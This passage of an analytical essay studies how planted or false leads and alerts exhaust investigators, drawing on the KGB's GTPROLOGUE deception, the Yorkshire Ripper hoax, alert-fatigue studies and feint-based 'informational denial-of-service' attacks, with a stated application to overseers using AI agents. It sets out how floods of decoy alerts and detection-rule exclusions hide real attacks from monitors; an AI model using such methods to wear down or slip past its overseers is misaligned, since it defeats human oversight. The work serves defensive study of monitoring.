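The overall interception rate in November was thus about the same as a year earlier, but it averages jet-powered drones with ordinary ones, which Ukraine stops more often. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on December 6 that his forces were stopping 80% of jet-powered Shaheds and 95 to 100% of ordinary ones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The rate for jets had been about 55% in September. Figures for one week in late November are slightly lower, at 77% for jets and 91% for other drones, with 255 jets and roughly 70 others getting through (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet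 Shaheds in a week*).

Jets are weapons, so their success is not evidence that decoys work, but they have made the defence expensive again. F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jets shot down, and Drapatyi said that air-to-air missiles were in short supply. The slower drones still take effort to stop as well. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jets and 4,455 ordinary attack drones and decoys among the month's interceptions.

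An overseer who uses AI agents to investigate leads for a few cents each is in the position Ukraine reached in the spring. Because checking is cheap, the adversary has a reason to switch to leads that the agents handle badly and that people have to examine themselves.

### Counterdeception and the plans that fell from the sky

Military doctrine on defending against deception starts with knowing how the enemy usually behaves and how it has deceived people before. Intelligence staff compare what they see with those patterns and look for things that don't fit. The only sign may be an analyst's feeling that something is wrong. The Department of the Army advises planners to give observed details more weight than strategic assumptions at some stages of an operation, because a deceiver who follows Magruder's principle will exploit those assumptions.

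The Army suggests confirming suspected deception with a working group of deception officers, intelligence analysts, operational planners and a red team, whose members play the enemy. The group works out what the enemy would want it to see, think and do, then reconstructs the story the enemy would tell and the channels it would use. It then sends intelligence collectors to test the resulting predictions. The exercise can justify the effort by revealing what the enemy wants to protect. In the factory example, asking who would gain from a day spent at the storage tank would give the inspector a reason to return to the river.

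Once the group has confirmed a deception, the commander can ignore it, expose it, defeat it or exploit it. Ignoring it means basing decisions on the enemy's real capabilities without revealing that anyone has noticed the deception. To exploit it, the commander pretends to be taken in so that the enemy keeps putting resources into a deception that no longer works.

All this takes up investigators' time and can also lead them to dismiss true information. In January 1940, a German aircraft carrying secret plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands lost its way and landed in Belgium. The officers on board tried to burn the plans, but the papers survived. In the Army's account, the Belgian authorities thought the papers had been planted, because they could not believe the Germans would be so careless. Germany invaded both countries that May, though with a changed plan.

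The earlier example of 200 leads shows when suspicion is worth the risk. Of those leads, 102 are planted and 98 are honest, and 9 of the honest ones point to real violations. The overseer has capacity for 100 full investigations. If checking a lead for signs of planting takes a tenth of the effort of a full investigation, screening all 200 leaves capacity for 80 full investigations.

| Result of screening | Violations found, on average |
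|---|---|
| No screening | 4.5 |
| Discards 90% of planted leads and no honest ones | 6.7 |
| Discards 90% of planted leads and 10% of honest ones, at random | 6.6 |
| Discards 50% of planted leads and 20% of honest ones, at random | 4.5 |
| Discards 90% of planted leads, half of the leads to real violations and 10% of the other honest ones | 3.8 |

Random mistakes do little harm if the screening is good at recognising planted leads, because every discarded lead frees effort to pursue another. Mediocre screening achieves nothing. The result is worst when an investigator is very good at spotting plants but distrusts anything that looks too good to be true, because the best evidence of a real violation often does. The Belgian authorities made this mistake, if the Army's account is right.

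It helps to check what a lead claims separately from how it arrived. For example, an invasion plan implies troops and supplies in particular places, and scouts can look for them no matter how suspicious the plan seems.

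## Two investigations steered by false leads

Checking a lead's claims gives little protection against an adversary who can make them come true. In June 1987 a KGB officer warned the CIA that Moscow was about to send it a series of false volunteers, people who would offer to spy for the Americans while working for the KGB. They began to arrive in July, as he had described, and kept coming for four more months. The officer was also a false volunteer, and the KGB had arranged both his warning and the volunteers he warned about.

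The CIA gave him the codename GTPROLOGUE. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), written for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reconstructs the case from public accounts because the original files are still secret, as far as Orleans knows. Those accounts sometimes contradict one another. For example, one book by two former CIA officers starts the case in June 1988, a year later than most of the others.

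### The traitor and the cover story

On June 13, 1985, Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer in the CIA division that ran spies in the Soviet bloc, sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States. The price was $2 million. During the rest of 1985 and 1986, the CIA learned piece by piece that it was losing these agents and began to look for the cause. To keep the CIA from suspecting a traitor, the KGB spread two other explanations. One was that the KGB had bugged the CIA's station in the Moscow embassy. The other was that brilliant Soviet surveillance and careless CIA methods had given the agents away.

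The bugging story came from "Mister X", an anonymous writer who claimed to be a KGB officer and sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn in 1986. The CIA later concluded that he did not exist. It also investigated Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the embassy whom the KGB had entrapped through a woman. After Lonetree turned himself in, the division questioned him at length and decided that he had not helped the KGB bug the station. Only the Mister X lead was planted, but both investigations took effort that could have gone into looking for a traitor.

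The KGB had long used false volunteers partly for this purpose. According to Orleans, it valued them for learning an enemy's methods, planting false information, and tying up the enemy's people in useless work.

### The officer on the night train

Aleksandr Zhomov, 32, had served in the KGB for ten years and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. In May 1987, on the overnight train to Leningrad, he passed the CIA's station chief, Jack Downing, a long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he would spy for the CIA because he wanted to leave for America.

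Zhomov also dictated how they would communicate. Every Friday night Downing was to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave his car unlocked with his briefcase inside. Zhomov would then leave documents in the briefcase while pretending to search it. Downing complied, but Zhomov came only about once a month, on unpredictable Fridays, so Downing received nothing on roughly three Fridays in four. The arrangement also prevented the CIA from questioning Zhomov at length in person.

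Some officers at headquarters found him suspiciously well placed and well timed, but they also had a rule of thumb that the KGB did not use its own staff officers as bait. The rule came from a 1971 study by a case officer named Burton Gerber. He reviewed the Soviet volunteers condemned by James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence until 1974, who believed that such volunteers were probably all plants. Gerber concluded, correctly, that most had probably been genuine. He also noticed that the KGB had not used a staff officer as bait in any of these cases, because one who really defected would do it great harm. Over the years his colleagues came to treat this observation almost as doctrine, though nothing on the public record suggests that Gerber meant it as a guarantee.

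Zhomov was a staff officer. Ames had worked in the division for years and had coached the KGB on making its false volunteers more convincing, so Orleans thinks he probably told the KGB about the rule. If he did, the KGB knew that taking one risk it had always avoided would make a false volunteer much more credible.

By 1987 Gerber was head of the division. He and his deputy, Paul Redmond, were suspicious of Zhomov but decided to accept him. They reasoned that a genuine volunteer would be valuable, and that a false one would reveal which subjects the KGB wanted to mislead them about. Their reasoning was sound about what the CIA would learn in each case, but it left out the effort of learning it.

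### Leads worked although known to be false

When Zhomov delivered his forecast, he also gave the KGB's supposed reason for sending the false volunteers, which was to keep the station too busy with vetting to have time for real ones. This was a truthful description of adversarial agenda setting, given to its target. In another delivery that month, he supplied a complete and accurate list of the agents the CIA had lost and attributed every loss to surveillance.

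The division told the Moscow station to take the false volunteers on anyway. If the CIA had turned them away, the KGB might have wondered who had warned the CIA, and suspicion could have fallen on Zhomov. Orleans reports that handling them soon took up a majority of the station's officers, time and other resources, citing a book co-written by Milt Bearden, who succeeded Gerber as head of the division in 1989, two years after these events. Elsewhere Orleans says only that the operation tied up "some" resources, so the proportion is uncertain. A clumsy mistake by the KGB proved that two of the volunteers were plants and gave the CIA a good excuse to drop them, but it apparently kept both.

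Working a lead that everyone knows to be false can be rational. In this case it was worthwhile only if

p × q × V > C

where p is the chance that Zhomov was genuine, q is the added risk that the KGB would catch him if the CIA turned the volunteers away, V is his value to the CIA, and C is the value of the work the station gave up. If p was one half and q was one fifth, Zhomov had to be worth more than ten times what the station gave up. The CIA could have reduced q quite easily. A station without an inside source would presumably have refused some volunteers and dropped others once they looked doubtful, so it could have done the same without telling the KGB much.

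The arrival of the volunteers also made Zhomov look reliable, since he had predicted it, but it should have counted for very little. His forecast would have come true if he was genuine, and also if the KGB controlled him, because the KGB decided whom to send. When an event is equally likely on both hypotheses, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged. A report that did the KGB real damage would have been better evidence, but Zhomov never produced one after these first deliveries.

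The KGB's mistake was also better evidence. Zhomov claimed that the surveillance service had become too skilful for the CIA to evade, yet the same service had just carelessly exposed two of its own plants. The station seems to have blamed the mistake on the service's usual low standards, but Orleans points out that it should have counted against Zhomov's story.

### Hard questions and a missed ferry

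The counterintelligence officers investigating the losses wanted to send Zhomov questions that would test whether he was genuine. Some of the division's leaders resisted, fearing that sharp questions would "make him mad". When the officers did get questions through, he answered vaguely or implausibly, or said he was saving his most sensitive information until the CIA had got him safely out of Russia, though he never asked when that would be.

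In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of Zhomov's service, defected in New Jersey and recognised Zhomov from a photograph. Papushin knew him as a happily married man who doted on his daughter, which undermined Zhomov's stated motive. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters with access to the case were holding an informal vote after each exchange with Zhomov. A majority judged him genuine in only about half of these votes.

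The division then tested Zhomov by offering to smuggle him out. A false volunteer could hardly pass this test, because the KGB would have had to deliver one of its own officers to the CIA for questioning. Zhomov was to travel to Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki on an altered American passport, for which he supplied the photographs. He was due to leave on July 10, 1990, but had not reached Helsinki by July 14. That night, on the Leningrad train, a man slipped the new station chief's wife an angry note complaining that the false identity was too risky to use. When the couple reached Leningrad, they saw Zhomov openly working with the team following them. The division's leaders concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the beginning.

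The CIA had taken three years to reach that answer. An earlier offer to get Zhomov out would have settled the matter, but if he was genuine, the CIA would have lost its source inside the KGB. The offer also showed the KGB one of the CIA's escape routes.

### What the KGB gained

Orleans finds no evidence that Zhomov persuaded the CIA to favor the surveillance story over the theory of a human traitor. At most, CIA officers treated the story as one possibility worth investigating. The KGB may only have wanted to buy time, and Ames did remain free for years. CIA investigators began to look at him in November 1989, when he was one of several suspects, and concentrated on him only in the spring of 1991. He was arrested in 1994. But the hunt lasted more than three years after Zhomov missed the ferry, so other things must also have slowed it.

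The false volunteers took up time that the Moscow station could have spent on real ones, though Orleans does not name anyone the station missed for this reason. The CIA did wrongly discard one genuine volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko, a former academic who had been able to leave the Soviet Union. In 1989 it dismissed his reporting as possibly controlled by the KGB. The CIA had time to listen to him, but it apparently distrusted him because of Zhomov's planted warning about false volunteers. Ames was one of the few officers who argued that Zhomov's information did not apply to Fedorenko.

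GTPROLOGUE therefore meets three of the four conditions for adversarial agenda setting fairly clearly. The station's time was limited, the leads gave it reasons to act, and the KGB had created them to gain from the station's effort. The fourth condition, displacement, is likely, but there is little public evidence for it.

### The letters and the tape

There is much better evidence of displacement in the hunt for the Yorkshire Ripper. Between 1975 and 1980 Peter Sutcliffe, a lorry driver from Bradford, murdered 13 women in the north of England and tried to murder seven more. Byford (1981) reviewed the investigation for the British government in *The Yorkshire Ripper Case*, with access to police files and officers of every rank.

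In March 1978 two letters signed "Jack the Ripper" arrived from Sunderland, in north-east England. One went to George Oldfield, the assistant chief constable of West Yorkshire who led the hunt, and the other to a newspaper. Oldfield received a third letter a year later and, in June 1979, a cassette on which a man with a north-eastern accent mocked him for failing to catch the killer. The speaker, later nicknamed "Wearside Jack", had nothing to do with the murders. The police did not identify him until 2005, when DNA from an envelope led them to John Humble, a Sunderland man with no known connection to Sutcliffe.

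West Yorkshire's detectives gave the first two letters low priority until saliva on the third envelope showed that the sender belonged to a blood group shared by about 6% of men. The letters claimed responsibility for the murder of Joan Harrison in Preston in 1975, and her killer belonged to the same group. If Harrison was one of the Ripper's victims, the match seemed to show that the letters were authentic, but the letters were the main reason for thinking that she was. Byford points out that each conclusion depended on the other, and that both were wrong.

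A hoaxer would have had a 6% chance of sharing the killer's blood group, so the match multiplied the odds that the letter writer had killed Harrison by about 17. If detectives had thought this 10% likely before the match, they should have thought it about 65% likely afterwards. In 1980 senior officers said publicly that they were 99% sure the letters and tape came from the Ripper. For the blood group to make them 99% sure even that the writer had killed Harrison, they would have had to be about 86% sure before the match. They would also have needed to show that Harrison's killer was the Ripper.

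They had other reasons for confidence. The writer had predicted that the next victim would be older and had named Manchester as a possible location. Two months later Sutcliffe murdered Vera Millward, aged 41, in Manchester. The third letter referred to her treatment at a local hospital, which West Yorkshire's detectives believed the press had not reported. However, the writer had also named Liverpool, and later promised a murder in Bradford, but the next one took place in Halifax.

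### From a lead to a rule

The Byford report regards the decision to spend heavily on finding the author as a matter of professional judgement, but it condemns the police for then using the letters and tape to clear other people. In May 1979 the police approved a practice of eliminating suspects whose handwriting did not match. On September 13 they sent every force in the country a notice listing grounds for elimination, which included any blood group other than B and any accent that was not north-eastern.

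Sutcliffe had a Yorkshire accent. On July 29, 1979, two detectives, Laptew and Greenwood, interviewed him because police observers had recorded his car in the red-light districts of three cities. They spent almost two hours with him and his wife and reported their doubts about him. They did not know that colleagues had already interviewed him four times in the same investigation. A superintendent eliminated him as a suspect because his handwriting did not match the letters, and the police closed the file on August 23. Ten days later Sutcliffe murdered Barbara Leach, a 20-year-old student. Another pair of detectives took a new handwriting sample in October, and the police eliminated him again.

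The rule was attractive because the police had far more suspects than they could investigate. Suppose they have 10,000 suspects and time to investigate 1,000 properly, and 600 of the 10,000 match the man on the tape. If the tape is a hoax, the killer is no more likely than any other suspect to be among the 600.

| How investigators use the lead | Chance of investigating the killer if the lead is genuine | Chance if it is a hoax |
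|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and choose 1,000 suspects at random | 10% | 10% |
| Eliminate everyone who does not match | 100% | 6% |
| Investigate the matches first, then 400 others at random | 100% | 10% |

Using the lead to decide whom to investigate first does no harm in this example, even if the lead is false. Ruling people out because of it lowers the chance of success if it is false, and leaves the time for 400 investigations unused.

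The real loss was probably much greater, because the example assumes that investigators know nothing else about any suspect. When they do know more, an elimination rule lets one doubtful piece of evidence override all of it. In Sutcliffe's case, the police had sightings of his car and a new £5 note from a victim's handbag, which they had traced to the wages of a few local firms. By early 1980 they had narrowed the likely recipients to 241 employees, including him.

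The tape also influenced people outside the police. Trevor Birdsall, a friend of Sutcliffe, had suspected him of attacking a woman in 1975 and was relieved to hear that the Ripper came from the north-east. He did not go to the police until November 1980, after the last murder.

### The overloaded card index

The letters and tape added to the workload of the police incident room in Leeds, though senior detectives had expected them to reduce it. Staff there kept the investigation's records on paper, and the main index eventually held 267,962 names. The police announced the tape at a press conference in June 1979 and in October launched a publicity campaign worth about £1 million, mostly paid for by local businesses. Callers swamped the room with information of little value when it already had a large backlog. After a murder in Halifax that April, commanders had moved the room's whole team of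 outside investigators to the new case.

The backlog remained when Birdsall wrote anonymously to the police in November 1980 with Sutcliffe's name, address and employer. A sergeant gave the letter top priority, and a clerk found three existing cards for Sutcliffe and filled in a form ordering an interview. She put the form in a filing basket to wait for copies of the earlier papers, and it was still there when police arrested Sutcliffe in January.

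In the north-east, incident rooms in Sunderland and Durham handled another 37,799 tasks. Northumbria Police, the local force, spent more than £600,000 on the search, even though its senior officers had come to believe the tape was a hoax. They continued out of loyalty to West Yorkshire and because finding the hoaxer would prove them right. Like the Moscow station, they pursued a lead they believed to be false to protect something else.

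Byford counts three women murdered and two severely injured during the period when the hoaxer diverted the police. The police might not have saved all five even without the hoax, because the incident room was in difficulty before the tape arrived. Detectives had interviewed Sutcliffe twice in November 1977, before the first letter, without examining his car, whose tyres probably matched tracks from a murder scene. In February 1980 they cleared him again because his wife and mother gave him an alibi. The Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament that the police had given "excessive credence" to the letters and tape, and that the overloaded incident room was another serious handicap (Hansard, 1982). He accepted that an earlier arrest would have saved some of the later victims.

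### Warnings and exposure

Detective Inspector Zackrisson of Northumbria Police tested whether the writer knew anything that only the killer could know. He compared the letters and tape with press coverage and found that a diligent reader could have learned every detail there. He also noticed that the first two letters did not mention Yvonne Pearson, whom Sutcliffe had murdered in January 1978. Nobody found her body until March 26, after both letters had arrived, so the writer, who was trying hard to prove that he was the killer, could have done so by mentioning her. He did not claim her murder until the third letter, when her death was public knowledge.

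Northumbria's senior officers accepted this analysis and discussed it with West Yorkshire several times. Lancashire Police, who were investigating the Harrison murder, refused to eliminate anyone because of the letters and tape. In West Yorkshire itself, Detective Chief Superintendent Gilrain ruled within two weeks of the September notice that accent or blood group alone was not enough to eliminate someone, but the official view remained that the tape was genuine. In January 1980, a visiting commander from London's Metropolitan Police reported that the letters' author was probably the killer, but warned that this was not certain. Advisers from other forces were more sceptical that December.

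By then, changing course would have been very hard. The police would have had to recheck everyone they had eliminated, using records the incident room could barely search, and admit in public that the rule had been a mistake. Byford thinks fear of that admission was the main reason they resisted the advice.

On January 2, 1981, police in Sheffield arrested Sutcliffe with a prostitute in a car that had stolen number plates. No review of the tape had led them to him. The next day an officer went back to the scene and found a hammer and a knife that Sutcliffe had hidden there. According to Byford, the West Yorkshire detectives could still have eliminated him as a suspect because of his accent and handwriting, but the weapons persuaded them that he was the killer. He soon confessed.

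### A hoax without an adversary

The Ripper hoax meets the conditions that are in doubt for GTPROLOGUE: the police had more leads than they had time to investigate, the letters deserved investigation, and the search for their author displaced work on Sutcliffe. But the definition also requires somebody who created or promoted the lead in order to gain from the effort spent on it, which is clear in GTPROLOGUE and doubtful here. Sutcliffe gained from the hoax but neither created nor promoted it. Judging by the mockery on the tape, the hoaxer seems to have enjoyed the chase, so he comes closer to the definition than the resident who complains about night flights and only wants the complaints upheld. Still, he had no known interest in keeping the police away from Sutcliffe, and could have enjoyed the chase just as much if they had caught the killer in the meantime. The case is better described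 as a hoax that had the effects of adversarial agenda setting.

The hoax is still evidence about how investigators respond, because the police would have had the same letters and tape if Sutcliffe had sent them through an accomplice. It is weaker evidence that an adversary could mislead investigators this way on purpose. The hoaxer was lucky that his blood group matched that of Harrison's killer, and that an older woman died in Manchester after he had mentioned an older victim and that city as possibilities, whereas the KGB could make its own forecast come true.

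The two cases also differ sharply in how much effort it took to plant a lead. Humble needed three letters and a cassette, and his hoax led to at least £1.6 million of spending on publicity and on the search in Northumbria. The KGB had to risk a staff officer, hand over accurate information, and supply false volunteers for months. Its total effort is unknown, so nobody can say whether it was less than the effort it made investigators waste.

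In both cases, investigators used a quick test instead of a full investigation. The CIA was readier to trust Zhomov because he was a staff officer, and the police cleared Sutcliffe because he did not sound or write like the man on the tape. Colleagues raised good objections in both organisations. West Yorkshire's commanders followed the tape because they believed it, while the CIA's officers doubted Zhomov throughout but still gave him their time, because he might have been genuine and they did not want to lose him. Investigators can therefore doubt a lead and still give it as much time as they would if they believed it.

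Like the Army's historical examples, these two cases are well known because of how they turned out, so we can't infer from them how often planted leads succeed. Even these histories include some failed plants. Before 1985 the CIA had correctly identified several KGB volunteers as false and was running them only to learn what the KGB wanted. Their names were among the first that Ames sold. A researcher would need a list of all the leads an adversary had planted to calculate a success rate, and usually only the adversary has that list.

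## What repeated false alarms do to human reviewers

Records of accidental false leads are much easier to obtain than records of planted ones, because hospital and security software logs every warning and what the reviewer did about it. Researchers have used these records and laboratory experiments to study alert fatigue, in which reviewers respond less as warnings multiply or repeat.

Reviewers can stop responding to warnings for several reasons. They may be overloaded, with more warnings than they can sort into useful and useless. They may be desensitised, so that the same warning has less effect with each repetition, even when they have plenty of time. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines during a long watch. People also miss rare things simply because they are rare. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Cutting the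 number of warnings relieves overload, for example, but reviewers who no longer notice a familiar warning may need it to look different.

### Overload and desensitisation

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether overload or desensitisation better explains alert fatigue, using the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinics' software gave them about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

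If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative warnings should have accepted fewer. The researchers couldn't judge a million warnings one by one, so as a stand-in for uninformative warnings they used repeats, which the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per appointment, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients or appointments a clinician had in a year made no difference, so acceptance seems to depend on how many warnings need attention at once rather than on total workload.

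If clinicians were becoming desensitised, their response to a new reminder should have declined in the months after the clinics introduced it. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders among 46 clinicians and found no such decline. They cite another study in which doctors' response to on-screen requests to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The finding about repeats is also hard to interpret, because a clinician who dismisses a warning for the third time may have stopped reading it or may already have dealt with the problem.

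If extra reminders really do cause the 30% fall, they soon defeat their purpose. The average number of reminders a clinician accepts per appointment would be

n × a × 0.7ⁿ

where n is the number of reminders and a is the acceptance rate when there are hardly any. This total peaks at three reminders, so adding a fourth would lower it. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anybody received. Clinicians who received more may have differed in other ways. One result fits overload badly, since clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders.

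### Long watches and rare targets

Clinic records show whether a clinician accepted a warning, but not whether that was the right decision. In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 volunteers at a US Air Force base watched a scrolling list of network addresses for 40 minutes. They had to press a key whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. Each worked in one of four conditions, which differed in how fast the list moved and how often a match appeared.

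| | Match in 5% of updates | Match in 20% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% detected | 89% detected |
| 16 updates a minute | 56% detected | 77% detected |

Detection stayed at about 80% for the first half hour and fell to 69% in the last ten minutes. The faster list did the most harm when matches were rare, although this combined effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Sending reviewers many false alerts would push them towards this worst condition, because alerts would arrive faster and a smaller share of them would be real.

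Sawyer and colleagues suggest that security staff are vulnerable to deliberate deception of this kind, but they infer this from the results, as nobody tried to deceive the volunteers. The groups were also small. In the slow condition with rare matches, six people saw a combined total of only 24 matches in each ten-minute period. They had three seconds to respond, whereas a security analyst can usually go back to an alert.

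Radiologists and airport screeners miss rare targets even though the images they examine stay in view until they choose to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this kind of search with watching for brief signals. In the best-known experiment, published in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed four times as large a share of targets when these appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later studies, reviewed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found the same weakness in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

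People who seldom find anything may miss targets because they give up each search sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many misses occur because the searcher never looks at the target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. In their experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

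Planted leads also make real violations rarer among the leads, which could make staff more likely to overlook a violation when they investigate it. In the earlier example, 102 planted leads cut the average number of violations found from 9 to 4.5, assuming that staff recognise every violation they investigate. If staff missed a fifth of those 4.5 because violations had become rarer, they would find only 3.6.

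It is hard to make people better at finding rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy was to insert periods in which targets were common and tell people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than screening each image twice.

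The successful remedy suggests that different kinds of planted leads could affect reviewers differently. False leads make real findings rarer among the leads reviewers check, but a real, minor violation committed as a distraction gives them something to find, so it could keep them alert even as it takes up their time.

### What hospitals learned by removing alerts

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, studied a Japanese university hospital that removed two kinds of low-priority alert, which together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One only notified doctors that a drug was classed as powerful. The other warned them that the hospital would receive less money because the prescription contained seven or more drugs, and asked whether they could change it.

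The researchers also surveyed the hospital's 615 doctors and dentists, of whom 154 replied. Among those who prescribed drugs, 81% said there were too many alerts and 55% admitted they sometimes dismissed one without checking its content. But 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a serious prescribing error.

In their abstract, Takizawa and colleagues say that removing the alerts did not significantly change prescribing, but their detailed results include two significant changes. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point when the alert was removed (p = 0.01). The share containing powerful drugs began to decline gradually (p = 0.01), which the loss of a warning can hardly explain, so something else was probably changing too. The hospital observed no harm to patients from the removal. The seven-drug alert may still have been restraining doctors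 slightly, although they had ranked it the second most troublesome. An alert that people resent and usually dismiss may therefore have some effect.

The analysis covered only these two prescribing rates. It did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the main benefit an overseer would want from removing the others.

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who used "alert fatigue" to describe quite different experiences. Some failed to notice alerts at all. Many recognised an alert by its title or layout and closed it without reading further, often without feeling tired by it. One compared the process to "whack-a-mole". Others complained that it was hard to work out what an alert meant. Doctors who skimmed or overlooked alerts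 worried more about missing something important, while those who worked through them complained of lost time. Some became careful again after making a mistake, then slipped back once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

### Security analysts

Real attacks are even rarer in a security operations centre than cancers are in breast screening. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were real attacks.

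*99% False Positives* (2022), by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven centres. Its title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false. Most of the alarms counted as false were correct detections of legitimate activity. One company sold a type of folding table called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because the same words are a command to delete data. Analysts could not switch the alarm off because it might also catch a real attack. In the survey, 12 of the 20 practitioners agreed that most intrusion detectors produced an overwhelming number of alerts, and 4 disagreed.

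Alahmadi and colleagues also describe how staff at the US retailer Target ignored a correct alarm in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection system spotted malicious software, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Intruders then stole customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues think the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the system, but nobody can tell from one case how much false alarms contributed.

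For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. An overseer who asks why an analyst closed an alarm may therefore learn little about how carefully the analyst examined it.

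None of this measures how much worse analysts perform because of false alarms. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that researchers had published few controlled experiments on analysts' performance, and offers a set of real alarms and a platform for running more such experiments.

### Feints that hide real attacks

In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021), Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, engineers at New York University, model what happens when somebody produces false alarms on purpose. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a computer so many requests that it can't serve its real users. The attack Huang and Zhu describe floods human reviewers with alerts to use up their attention. The attacker launches many feints, which trigger alerts but do little damage, and hides real attacks among them. In one example, operators at a nuclear power station are busy with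 alerts about failed database logins while the attacker slowly changes the reactor's temperature.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models the operator more fully. The operator inspects one alert at a time, and each new alert that arrives during an inspection adds stress. Moderate stress leaves the operator efficient, but beyond a threshold efficiency falls, and a minute of inspection counts as less than a minute of effective time. The operator may also abandon an unfinished inspection for a newer alert that looks more urgent. An alert is resolved only if the operator spends enough effective time on it before moving on.

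Their defence, also called RADAMS, makes some alerts less noticeable, for instance by removing the sound or using a pale colour. When the operator opens an alert, the software does this to the next few so that the operator can finish. It learns by trial and error how many to make less noticeable for each category of alert.

In the simplest version of the model, the operator always jumps to the newest visible alert, and the software hides the next m alerts completely. If alerts arrive at random and an average of L arrive in the time one inspection takes, the chance of finishing an inspection is

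e⁻ᴸ × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵐ/m!)

Operators don't check hidden alerts, however, so they inspect only one alert in every m + 1. The table assumes that an operator who finishes an inspection always reaches the right answer.

| Alerts hidden each time | Chance of finishing (L = 1) | Share of all alerts resolved (L = 1) | Chance of finishing (L = 2) | Share of all alerts resolved (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
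| 0 | 37% | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 74% | 37% | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 31% | 68% | 23% |
| 3 | 98% | 25% | 86% | 21% |

When one new alert arrives per inspection, hiding alerts does not increase the share resolved. When two arrive, hiding two at a time raises that share from 14% to 23%, and hiding more than two is less effective. An operator who finished every inspection before taking the next alert to arrive would resolve more, at 1 / (1 + L) of the alerts, where L is the number arriving per inspection. That is 50% in the first case and 33% in the second. In this simple version, interruptions account for much of the loss, and a rule against switching works better than hiding a fixed number of alerts.

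Huang and Zhu simulated the full model with average gaps of 6 to 15 seconds between alerts. The best policy lowered expected losses by 16 to 20%, depending on the category of alert. They also gave the attacker a fixed budget and varied the mix of feints and real attacks. When a feint used a tenth as much of the budget as a real attack, the defence no longer helped once feints exceeded 80% of the total. When a feint used half as much, the attacker did best with roughly equal numbers of each.

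No person inspected alerts in this work. Huang and Zhu based the operator's response to stress on general psychology and took typical arrival and inspection times from earlier publications. Their simulation also leaves out innocent activity, so every alert comes from the attacker. In the centre with tens of thousands of alerts a day, 99.99% of alerts were not real attacks, even without known feints. If the 80% limit applies to all false alerts, not just planted ones, many real centres already far exceed it.

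### Silencing alerts permanently

Security staff often add an exclusion to a detection rule, which stops it from raising alerts in particular circumstances, such as when a known backup program is running. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

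Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones to detect a particular attack method as on rules with backups (p = 0.49). Dhananjeyan and Kumaran think this is because staff review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review.

Exclusions can also help an intruder avoid detection. An intruder without special privileges could meet 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location. The study did not look for intruders who had done so. It also covered a shared library of rules that organisations may adapt before using.

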